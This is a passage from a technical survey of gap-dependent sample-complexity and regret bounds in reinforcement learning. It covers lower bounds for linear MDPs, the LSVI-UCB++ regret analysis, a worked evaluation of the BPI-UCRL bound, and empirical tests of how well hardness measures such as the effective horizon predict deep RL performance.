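episodes. For every ε there may be a state that is exactly this rare, so more data always leave some loss.

Under the stronger assumption, no state on the optimal path can be that rare, and the loss reaches exactly zero after a finite number of episodes. The learner makes no mistake once its lower estimate for the best action a⋆ in each of these states is above Q⋆(s,a⋆) − Δ_min. For any wrong action a, this gives

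Q̲(s,a⋆) > Q⋆(s,a⋆) − Δ_min ≥ Q⋆(s,a) ≥ Q̲(s,a),

so the learner picks a⋆. By Hoeffding's inequality, about H⁴/Δ_min² samples of a⋆ are enough, since the error at each step must be below Δ_min/H and values can be as large as H. A sharper inequality that uses the variance removes one factor of H, and dividing by w_min converts samples into episodes.

In the example, the loss these bounds guarantee falls like 1/√N until it reaches about Δ_min/H = 0.05, then like 1/N down to about 0.006, and then drops to zero at about 160,000 episodes. Further episodes only make failure less likely. Solving the third bound for δ gives a failure probability of roughly exp(−N w_min Δ_min²/H³), so ten times as many episodes reduce it to about e⁻¹⁰.

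The upper and lower bounds in the last two rows still differ by a factor of H², or 100 at ten steps. If both coverage assumptions hold, Wang, Cui and Du can replace H⁴ in the second row with H³, but this adds a term H log(1/δ)/w_min, which they believe is unnecessary. Their main analysis assumes known rewards, but they state that the results extend to unknown, noisy ones.

The algorithm doesn't need to know Δ_min, κ or w_min. But a user doesn't know them either, so they can't use the formulas to tell whether a dataset is large enough. The online bounds have the same limitation.

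A rate of 1/ε is also possible when the learner collects its own data. *Achieving Instance-dependent Sample Complexity for Constrained Markov Decision Process* (2024) proves a bound of order log²(1/ε)/ε for problems that limit the resources a policy can use. Its gap measures how much value the learner would lose if it couldn't take one of the optimal policy's actions in some state. The bound also applies without these limits. In that case, its dependence on ε is better than that of the worst-case rate SA/((1−γ)³ε²), but its dependence on S and 1/(1−γ) is worse.

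### When a constant gap doesn't help

A table is no use if the shop sells thousands of products and almost never sees the same combination of stock levels twice. The usual remedy is to describe each state and action by a vector φ(s,a) of d features, such as the amount of shelf space left and the day of the week. In the simplest version, Q⋆ is linear in the features:

Q⋆_h(s,a) = φ(s,a) · θ_h.

The learner knows φ and has to find only the d unknown numbers in θ_h for each step, instead of a value for every state and action. In 2020, Weisz and colleagues proved that the number of episodes needed can still grow exponentially with d, even with a simulator. Their example has an exponentially small gap at the last step, which left open whether problems with large gaps are easy.

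With a simulator, the learner can use the gap to find the best actions, working backward from the last step. At that step, it samples a small number of well-chosen state-action pairs and fits θ_H accurately enough to predict every Q⋆ value to within less than half the gap. It then knows the best action in every state at that step, so it can collect unbiased samples of Q⋆ at the step before, and it repeats this process back to the first step. Without a gap, small errors at one step could grow at each earlier one.

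For online learning, Wang, Wang and Kakade (2021), in *An Exponential Lower Bound for Linearly-Realizable MDPs with Constant Suboptimality Gap*, proved that a constant gap isn't enough. In their problem, any algorithm needs at least 2^{c·min(d,H)} episodes, for some constant c, to find a policy within 0.05 of the best with probability above 0.1. The problem works like this:

- There are m ordinary states, numbered 1 to m, and a final state f that the learner can't leave. There are also m actions, one of which, a⋆, is secretly the best. Each episode starts in a random ordinary state.
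- Each number i has a known vector v_i of length 1. The vectors are nearly perpendicular, so the product v_i · v_j of two different ones lies between −1/6 and 1/6. In d dimensions, there is room for about exp(d/288) such vectors, and m is set to this number.
- In state i, a wrong action j ≠ i leads to state j with probability p = v_i · v_j + 1/3, which is between 1/6 and 1/2, and otherwise to f. Its reward is −p/3.
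- The secret action gives a reward of p, with j = a⋆ in the formula, and leads to f. Action i in state i also leads to f and gives 1/8.
- In f, one action gives nothing and all others give −1.

An optimal policy takes the secret action at once, so state j has value v_j · v⋆ + 1/3, where v⋆ is the vector of a⋆. A wrong action j in state i is then worth

−p/3 + p(v_j · v⋆ + 1/3) = p(v_j · v⋆).

The negative reward cancels the constant 1/3, leaving an expression that is linear in the unknown v⋆, with known features p·v_j. The secret action fits the same formula because v⋆ · v⋆ = 1. One more feature covers action i in state i and the final state.

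The gap is at least 1/24 in every state. In any state i other than a⋆, the secret action a⋆ is worth at least 1/6, action i is worth 1/8, and every other action is worth at most 1/2 × 1/6 = 1/12. In state a⋆, action a⋆ is worth 1/8 and every other action is worth at most 1/12, so a⋆ is still the best by at least 1/24.

Before the last step, the rewards and transitions of wrong actions contain no information about which action is secret. At the last step, every reward equals its linear formula and so contains some information about v⋆. The learner therefore finds the secret action only if it happens to try it or is still in an ordinary state at step H. At each step it stays in an ordinary state with probability at most 1/2, so it is still in one at step H with probability at most 2^{−(H−1)}.

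With d = 4,000 and H = 30, there are about a million actions, and at most one episode in 500 million reaches the last step, so a learner without a simulator would have to try actions almost blindly. With a simulator, it could sample last-step rewards directly and solve for v⋆ from at most 4,001 of them. Here, unlike in the tabular worst case, a simulator exponentially reduces the amount of data needed.

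Hard-to-reach states are only part of what makes this problem hard. Wang, Wang and Kakade modify it so that, for every state, some policy reaches it with certainty. In their version, the secret action leads to a state from which the learner can go anywhere. The number of samples needed is still exponential because the learner has to find the secret action first.

The result depends on having exponentially many actions, so it doesn't rule out algorithms that need a number of samples polynomial in A, d and H. The formula for m gives one action at d = 100 and about 32 at d = 1,000, so the construction describes what happens as d grows but isn't an obstacle at moderate d.

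### Assumptions that make learning affordable again

Some assumptions about the transitions reduce the number of samples needed to a polynomial. If transitions are deterministic and Q⋆ is linear, a 2017 algorithm by Wen and Van Roy needs polynomially many episodes even without a gap. If transitions are nearly deterministic, a gap is enough for polynomial learning, according to later work reported by Wang, Wang and Kakade.

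With more randomness, the difficulty is in the regression. To estimate Q⋆ at step h, the learner fits θ_h to the total rewards it receives by following its current policy after that step. Where that policy makes mistakes, the totals are too low. A gap keeps mistakes rare, because a policy that loses ε on average makes a mistake in at most a fraction ε/Δ_min of its episodes. But even a few wrong totals can greatly distort the fit in directions where the learner has little data.

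Wang, Wang and Kakade give two conditions that prevent this. The first limits how unevenly a policy's loss x = V⋆(s) − V^π(s) is spread over the states s that the policy reaches at each step:

E[x²] ≤ C · (E[x])².

The second condition limits how often the features can take extreme values in any direction, and Gaussian features satisfy it. Given a linear Q⋆, a gap and either condition, their algorithm finds an ε-optimal policy for small ε in a number of episodes polynomial in 1/ε, regardless of the number of actions. It keeps a set of exploration policies for each step. When the current policy leads to features that the earlier data cover poorly, the algorithm adds this policy to the set and refits that step.

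The exponential example violates the first condition. A policy that acts correctly in f and badly elsewhere has zero loss at step h except with probability at most 2^{−(h−1)}, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, C must be at least 2^{h−1}.

A stronger and more common assumption is that the transitions themselves are linear in the features:

P_h(s′|s,a) = φ(s,a) · θ_h(s′),

where θ_h(s′) is now an unknown vector for each next state. This is a linear MDP, the setting for which Wagenmaker and Jamieson first designed PEDEL. The expected value of any function of the next state is then linear in φ. When only Q⋆ is linear, this kind of regression is guaranteed to work only if the learner already has the right values at the next step. In a linear MDP, it also works with optimistic or otherwise wrong values, so the learner can explore by optimism as it does with a table.

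If a simulator is available as well, the gap removes the dependence on ε almost entirely. For the algorithm GSS-E, which chooses the pairs to sample by experiment design, Al-Marjani and colleagues give a bound of order

dH⁴(log(1/δ) + d)/(Δ_min + ε)².

For d = H = 10, Δ_min = 0.1, ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, GSS-E's bound is about 130 million samples, compared with 10 billion for the worst-case lower bound d²H²/ε². As ε goes to 0, GSS-E's bound stays finite, while BESPOKE's grows without limit.

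### Gap-dependent regret in linear MDPs

For online learning in linear MDPs, the gap-dependent results concern regret. The earlier bounds for optimistic algorithms were of order d³H⁵/Δ_min. *Understanding Gap-Dependent Regret for Optimism-Based Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* improves this to

d²H³/Δ_min + d⁶H⁵,

up to logarithms, for LSVI-UCB++, an algorithm that was already close to optimal in the worst case. LSVI-UCB++ estimates values by regression, giving noisier samples less weight, and adds a bonus that is larger for features pointing in directions with little data.

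The proof counts only the episodes in which the learner makes a mistake. Let L be their number, and let X be the total amount by which the learner overestimates values at the first mistake of each such episode. Each mistake requires an overestimate of at least Δ_min, so L·Δ_min ≤ X. Adding up the bonuses from the first mistake onwards gives, up to constants and logarithms,

X ≤ d⁶H⁵ + d√(H³L).

Replacing L with X/Δ_min and solving for X gives the bound. X is also an upper limit on the regret, because the steps before the first mistake add no regret.

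The paper also proves that every algorithm has regret of at least order

dH³ log K/Δ_min

on some linear MDP, when K is at least (dH³/Δ_min²)². The earlier lower bound was dH/Δ_min, with no log K and two fewer powers of H. A rough count explains the new rate. The hard problem hides a doubtful action in about d directions at each of about H steps. Values vary by up to H, so settling each case takes on the order of H² log K/Δ_min² tries, and each wrong try costs Δ_min.

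The upper and lower bounds now have the same power of H and differ by a factor of d. For optimistic algorithms like LSVI-UCB++, which keep adding bonuses of this kind throughout learning, the paper proves a lower bound of d²H³/Δ_min when K is large enough. Removing the extra factor of d would therefore require a different way of exploring, not just a tighter analysis of these algorithms.

For problems of ordinary size, d⁶H⁵ is the larger part of the upper bound. With d = H = 10 and Δ_min = 0.1, it is 10¹¹, while d²H³/Δ_min is 10⁶ and the older bound, d³H⁵/Δ_min, is 10⁹. The new bound is smaller than the old one only when Δ_min is below about 1/d³, which is 0.001 here. A tabular problem is also a linear MDP with one feature for each state-action pair, so the shop has d = 100 and d⁶H⁵ = 10¹⁷, compared with 2 × 10⁷ for the corresponding term of StrongEuler. In the paper's simulations, however,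 LSVI-UCB++ had lower regret than the algorithms it was compared with.

All these bounds for linear MDPs depend on the smallest gap in the whole problem and require it to be positive. This is a strong requirement when there are infinitely many states. If the shop's stock were a continuous quantity, the best order would typically change from two crates to three at some level. The two orders would be equally good at that level, and the gap would become arbitrarily small near it. Δ_min would then be zero, and the bounds would give no information, even if the stock were rarely near that level.

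## Judging a gap-dependent bound, and whether gaps predict difficulty in practice

Most of the bounds so far have a similar form, a sum of 1/Δ² terms multiplied by log(1/δ), but their values on the same problem can differ by many orders of magnitude. A reader can learn a lot about a new bound from a few checks.

### What to check in a new bound

**The gap.** Two papers can use the same symbol for different gaps. Δ_min is the smallest value gap in StrongEuler's regret bound and the smallest policy gap in PEDEL's bound. In the two-step example with s0, s1 and s2, these gaps are 0.1 and 0.001, so 1/Δ_min² is 100 for the first and a million for the second. The best actions have a value gap of zero, so it also matters how the bound treats them. If each of them adds 1/ε² to the sum, the bound grows without limit as ε shrinks, however large the other gaps are.

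**Ties.** Some guarantees require a unique optimal policy. A quick test is to set one gap to zero and see whether the bound becomes infinite, stays finite, or even falls, as bounds based on Δ_min can. Ties are common in practice. In many video games, for example, several buttons do nothing in most situations.

The factor log(1/δ) is about 3 at δ = 0.05 and only about 14 at δ = 10⁻⁶. A guarantee that holds as δ goes to 0 can therefore leave out a term that is far larger than log(1/δ) at any δ a user would choose.

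**Lower-order terms.** In a bound of the form a/ε² + b/ε, the first term is larger only when ε is below a/b. For the original UCBVI, that means ε below 1/S, or 0.05 for the shop. In a gap-dependent bound, the lower-order term may never become negligible, as with MOCA on the two-step example.

**Factors of H.** The power of H in a bound depends partly on the paper's conventions. The worst-case rate of H³SA/ε² episodes falls to H²SA/ε² if the transitions are the same at every step. If a paper scales rewards so that an episode's total is at most 1, and measures ε on that scale, the H²SA/ε² rate becomes SA/ε². Counting steps instead of episodes then gives HSA/ε². The last three formulas describe the same difficulty. Other factors of H come from simplifications in the proof. Tirinzoni and colleagues expect that sharper bonuses would reduce the H⁴ in their bound for BPI-UCRL to H³.

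**Computation.** PEDEL's list of policies is too long to be practical for the shop. A stated running time can also cover only part of the work. Kone and Jamieson give S²AH operations per episode for PIPS, but that counts only a single draw from the posterior.

### Putting numbers into a bound

Tirinzoni and colleagues give every constant in their bound for BPI-UCRL, so a reader can evaluate it. With probability at least 1 − δ, the number of episodes is at most

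H⁴ · B · Σ_{h,s,a} 1/(p_min(s,a) · max{Δ_cond(s,a), ε}²), where

B = 720 log(3SAH/δ) + 1729 S log(1152 S²AH⁵ log(3SAH/δ)/(p_min ε²)).

The p_min inside the logarithm is the smallest one in the problem. The two-step example has S = 3, A = 2 and H = 2, and we set ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05.

1. H⁴ is 16.
2. log(3SAH/δ) is log 720 ≈ 6.58, so the first part of B is about 4,700.
3. The second logarithm is that of 4.4 × 10¹², which is about 29.1. The second part of B is therefore 1729 × 3 × 29.1 ≈ 151,000, and B is about 155,700.
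4. The sum over actions is about 1.03 million, as the table shows.

| State and action | p_min | Δ_cond | Contribution to the sum | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s0, a1 | 1 | 0 | 10,000 | 1% |
| s0, a2 | 1 | 0.396 | 6 | under 0.01% |
| s1, a1 | 0.99 | 0 | 10,101 | 1% |
| s1, a2 | 0.99 | 0.2 | 25 | under 0.01% |
| s2, a1 | 0.01 | 0 | 1,000,000 | 97% |
| s2, a2 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 10,000 | 1% |

For this three-state problem, the product is about 2.6 × 10¹² episodes, which would take about 80 years to simulate at a thousand episodes per second.

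*Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (2020), which introduced the algorithm, also gives a worst-case guarantee of order SAH⁴ log(1/δ)/ε². Without constants and logarithms, this is 3 × 2 × 16/0.0001 = 960,000 episodes. The gap-dependent bound, also without them, is 16 × 1.03 million, or about 16.5 million episodes, so the worst-case guarantee is tighter here.

The large term for a1 in s2 comes from the proof, which bounds a policy's loss by the largest bonus on its path and so requires a small bonus in s2. But when the algorithm stops depends on the difference between its upper and lower estimates, where each bonus is weighted by the probability of reaching its state. Even at its maximum of 1, the bonus in s2 would add at most 3 × 0.01 = 0.03 to that difference.

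The rough estimate from the stopping rule was 60 million episodes, about 1/40,000 of the theorem's bound. If the motorway closed on one trip in a million, the estimate would hardly change, but the bound would rise to about 3 × 10¹⁶ episodes.

The dependence on δ is just as uninformative at ordinary confidence levels, because about 97% of B comes from the part with the factor S, which hardly depends on δ. The part with log(1/δ) would equal it only at a δ of about 10⁻¹⁰⁰.

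So the bound can't predict the length of a run, but it does show how the guarantee changes with the problem. Halving ε, for instance, roughly quadruples both the bound and the estimate from the stopping rule. The bound also shows which state and action account for most of its samples, so a reader can check whether that part of the problem is really hard for the algorithm. Bounds are therefore more useful for ranking problems than for predicting run lengths, but the example with rarer closures shows that a loose bound can get even the ranking wrong.

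Algorithms with the same bound can also perform differently. *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* proves the same guarantees for BPI-UCRL and RF-UCRL, which collects data good enough for any reward function. In the paper's experiments, BPI-UCRL explored more efficiently when the reward function was fixed.

### Testing gaps against tabular learners

Conserva and Rauber (2022), in *Hardness in Markov Decision Processes*, compared measures of difficulty with the performance of real learners. Their software package, Colosseum, builds small MDPs and computes three measures for each:

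- The diameter is the expected number of steps between the two states that are farthest apart, using the best policy for the trip.
- The environmental value norm is the largest standard deviation of the next state's value after any action.
- The sum of 1/Δ(s,a) over the wrong actions comes from gap-dependent regret bounds.

Conserva and Rauber praise the gap-visitation complexity for combining gaps with the difficulty of reaching states, but they leave it out of their tests because they consider it too computationally demanding. Computing it for a known MDP takes one linear program per step. If c(s,a) is the number of samples needed of action a in state s, each program chooses visitation probabilities w to maximize t, subject to w(s,a) ≥ t·c(s,a) for every state s and action a. These programs would be slow for large MDPs but should be manageable for the small ones in Colosseum.

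The tests used five families of problems, including grid worlds, a chain of states and a frozen lake with holes in the ice. Conserva and Rauber made each family harder in four ways. They replaced the learner's action with a random one more often, made the environment ignore the action more often, added states, and added states while keeping 10% of actions random. Their benchmark was the regret of a good learner tuned separately for each MDP. They rescaled every quantity to between 0 and 1, so the results show only how fast each one grows.

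The sum of reciprocal gaps did not track difficulty well. It grew slightly faster than linearly with the amount of randomness and almost linearly with the number of states. On the frozen lake, where movement is already very random, extra randomness hardly changed it. Conserva and Rauber conclude that it underestimates the added difficulty of reaching states and isn't a particularly good measure of estimation difficulty either. The diameter reflected the difficulty of reaching states but overestimated the effect of randomness on regret. The value norm fell as randomness rose. Conserva and Rauber chose 20 benchmark problems for each of four settings by varying the diameter and the value norm, not the gaps.

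The sum of reciprocal gaps can mislead when actions become more random. Suppose that in the two-step example a random action replaces the driver's choice 90% of the time. All the gaps shrink to about a tenth of their size, and the sum of their reciprocals rises from 17.5 to about 178. But the worst policy now loses only about 0.05 per episode compared with the best, instead of 0.496, so a user who tolerates a loss of 0.05 could choose any policy.

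Conserva and Rauber argue that when every gap is small, a near-optimal policy is easy to find, so the number of samples needed probably falls as the sum of reciprocal gaps rises. This is true of finding a good policy but not of certifying one, as the flat MDP shows.

They also warn that the sum is "prone to severe numerical issues". One cause is rounding error in the computed V⋆ and Q⋆, which can make an exact tie appear as a gap of 10⁻¹⁵ and add 10¹⁵ to the sum. The user then has to pick a threshold below which a gap counts as zero, and the result depends on that choice. Gaps also don't reflect noise in the rewards, and that noise raises the number of samples needed too.

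The tests record regret, so they don't show how well the measures predict how many samples are needed to identify a good policy. The tuned learner also only approximates the best possible one.

### The gap of a random policy

Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table of values with a neural network. Two common algorithms are DQN (deep Q-network), which trains a network to estimate Q-values, and PPO (proximal policy optimization), which improves a network's policy in small steps. Both explore largely by acting at random, unlike MOCA or an optimistic learner.

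Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, asked which bounds predict how long algorithms such as PPO take to learn. They built complete tables of states and transitions for 155 deterministic problems from Atari games, the Procgen game collection and the MiniGrid grid worlds, some with tens of millions of states. In 104 of the problems, the action that would be best if all later actions were random is also optimal. PPO found an optimal policy within five million steps in 80 of these 104, but in only 15 of the other 51.

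They turned this observation into an algorithm, GORP (Greedy Over Random Policy). At each step of the episode, it does the following:

1. Try every sequence of k actions, and play at random after each one until the episode ends.
2. Repeat this m times for each sequence and average the total rewards.
3. Fix the first action of the best sequence and move on to the next step.

With A actions and T steps per episode, this takes T²A^k·m steps of experience. Laidlaw and colleagues write this as T²A^H, where H = k + log_A m, for the best choice of k and m, is the effective horizon. (Elsewhere, H is the number of steps per episode.) The total depends on a gap through m, the number of repeats, which grows like 1/Δ². Here Δ is now the gap in value between actions when each is followed by random play, after k − 1 steps of looking ahead.

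In the two-step example, random play earns 0.8 on average in s1 and 0.45 in s2. Choosing a1 in s0 and then acting at random therefore earns about 0.797, and choosing a2 earns 0.45. The gap under random play is about 0.35, close to the value gap of 0.396, so random play is enough to find the right action. But if a2 in s1 paid nothing instead of 0.7, random play would earn 0.45 in both states. The two actions in s0 would then look equally good under random play, and a learner would have to look ahead two steps to tell them apart, although the value gap would still be 0.396.

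The table compares several bounds with the number of steps that PPO and DQN needed. The rank correlation is 1 if a bound puts the problems in the right order. The typical error is the median factor by which a bound differs from the actual number of steps. The effective planning window is an earlier measure that uses only rewards within a fixed number of steps ahead.

| Predictor | Rank correlation with PPO | Rank correlation with DQN | Typical error, PPO | Typical error, DQN |
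|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 0.24 | 0.15 | 7 × 10¹⁰ | 5 × 10¹⁰ |
| States × actions × steps, for optimistic exploration | 0.26 | 0.31 | 20 | 31 |
| Effective planning window | 0.69 | 0.58 | 110,000 | 80,000 |
| Effective horizon | 0.81 | 0.74 | 31 | 67 |
| Steps needed by the other deep algorithm | 0.77 | 0.77 | 2.3 | 2.3 |

The effective horizon ranks the problems by difficulty about as well as one deep algorithm's results predict the ranking for the other. The bound for optimistic exploration is closer to the actual run lengths but ranks the problems poorly. Even the best predictor of difficulty is typically off by a factor of 31 or more in estimating the length of a run.

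This is good evidence for a gap-based measure, but not for the measures in most of the bounds described earlier, because none of the bounds compared uses value gaps. The rank correlations cover only the problems that each algorithm solved, and the algorithms didn't have to certify their policies, which PAC bounds require. The effective horizon was not always the better predictor. When Laidlaw and colleagues added extra rewards to guide the learner, the effective horizon's predictions of the change correlated with the actual change at 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN, compared with 0.20 and 0.70 for the effective planning window.

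*The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) extends the idea to random transitions, where a learner may never see the same state twice. Its algorithm, SQIRL, still explores at random, but it fits a neural network to the results instead of averaging over repeated visits. The effective horizon becomes k + log_A(1/Δ_k²), where Δ_k is the smallest gap in any state after k − 1 steps of looking ahead. In the two-step example, this is 1 + log₂ 100 ≈ 7.6, which exceeds the true horizon of 2 because it also includes the repeats needed to average out noise. One state with nearly tied actions can make the effective horizon very large, just as it can make Δ_min very small.

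They tested SQIRL on the same 155 problems, with a 25% chance at each step that the environment repeated the previous action. SQIRL solved 69, compared with 96 for PPO and 76 for DQN, and it never solved a problem that both of the others failed. Its run lengths had a rank correlation of 0.83 with PPO's, compared with 0.48 between PPO and DQN. They tuned k and the amount of data separately for each problem, so they present SQIRL as a tool for understanding deep reinforcement learning and not as a practical rival.

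### The same problem seen as pixels or numbers

Gaps are a property of the MDP, but a neural network also has to learn to interpret its observations. In *On the Limits of Tabular Hardness Metrics for Deep RL*, Conserva, Sasso and Rauber (2025) tested how much this matters using Pharos, a new library that can present the same MDP as an image or as a short list of numbers describing the state. They trained DQN with each type of observation on two kinds of small grid problem, a plain grid and a frozen lake, and on versions of the Atari games Freeway and Breakout with millions of states.

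On a plain 4 × 4 grid with no randomness, DQN's return was 0.10 with image observations and 1.00 with numeric ones. On one version of Breakout, it was about 50 with images and 34 with numbers. The gaps in each task are the same for both kinds of observation, so no function of the gaps could predict these differences.

Conserva and colleagues then fitted linear models to predict DQN's regret from the logarithms of the effective horizon, the sum of reciprocal gaps and the diameter. R² is the share of the variation in regret that a model accounts for.

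| Problems in the model | R² | Statistically significant predictors |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.09 | None |
| All, images only | 0.3 | None |
| All, numbers only | 0.6 | Most of the measures |
| Frozen lake | 0.96 | All three measures |
| Breakout | 0.92 | Gaps and type of observation |
| Freeway | 0.67 | Type of observation |
| Plain grid | 0.42 | Diameter |

Gaps help to predict regret within some families, but no single formula works across all of them. The high value for the frozen lake deserves some caution because the paper lists results for only six MDPs there (two lake sizes with three kinds of randomness), and a model with three measures and a constant can fit that few closely whatever the measures are. Observation type also had no significant effect in the model for the frozen lake, although DQN's return was at most 0.01 with images and between 0.71 and 0.98 with numbers.

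The low R² for the full set doesn't directly contradict the correlation of 0.81 that Laidlaw and colleagues found for the effective horizon. They ranked problems by the steps PPO needed and left out the ones it never solved. Conserva and colleagues predicted regret over a fixed number of steps, using one model for only four families of problems and two types of observation. They also trained PPO, whose performance had a correlation of 0.81 with DQN's, so their results probably don't depend on the choice of DQN.

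### Measures that don't use gaps

*Bad-Policy Density* (Abel, Allen and colleagues, 2021) proposes measuring difficulty by the share of deterministic policies whose value from the start is at most some threshold τ. In the two-step example with τ = 0.8, six of the eight policies are bad, so the density is 75%. A learner that tries policies at random needs 11 of them for a 95% chance of including a good one. For a chance of 1 − δ, it needs log δ divided by the logarithm of the density, rounded up. The paper's formula uses the share of good policies in place of the density, which would make a problem look easier as good policies became rarer.

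The density depends on the choice of τ, and it wouldn't change if the gap in s2 fell from 0.1 to 0.001. Abel and colleagues also prove that computing the density is NP-hard, whereas the gaps of a known MDP can be computed in a single backward pass. NP-hardness means that an efficient method for large problems is unlikely to exist.

Two recent measures use neural networks with random weights to estimate the difficulty of problems too large for a table. Policy information capacity measures how well the reward a network will earn can be predicted from its weights. A variant measures how well the weights predict whether the network will act optimally. High values are supposed to indicate an easy task. Nkhumise, Talamali and Gilra (2026), in *Issues with Measuring Task Complexity via Random Policies in Robotic Tasks*, tested both measures on simulated robot arms that had to reach a target. The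 order of difficulty of these tasks is known from control theory and from training learners on them. The first measure wrongly rated an arm with two joints as easier to control than an arm with one, and the second wrongly rated tasks that reward only success as easier than tasks that also reward getting closer.
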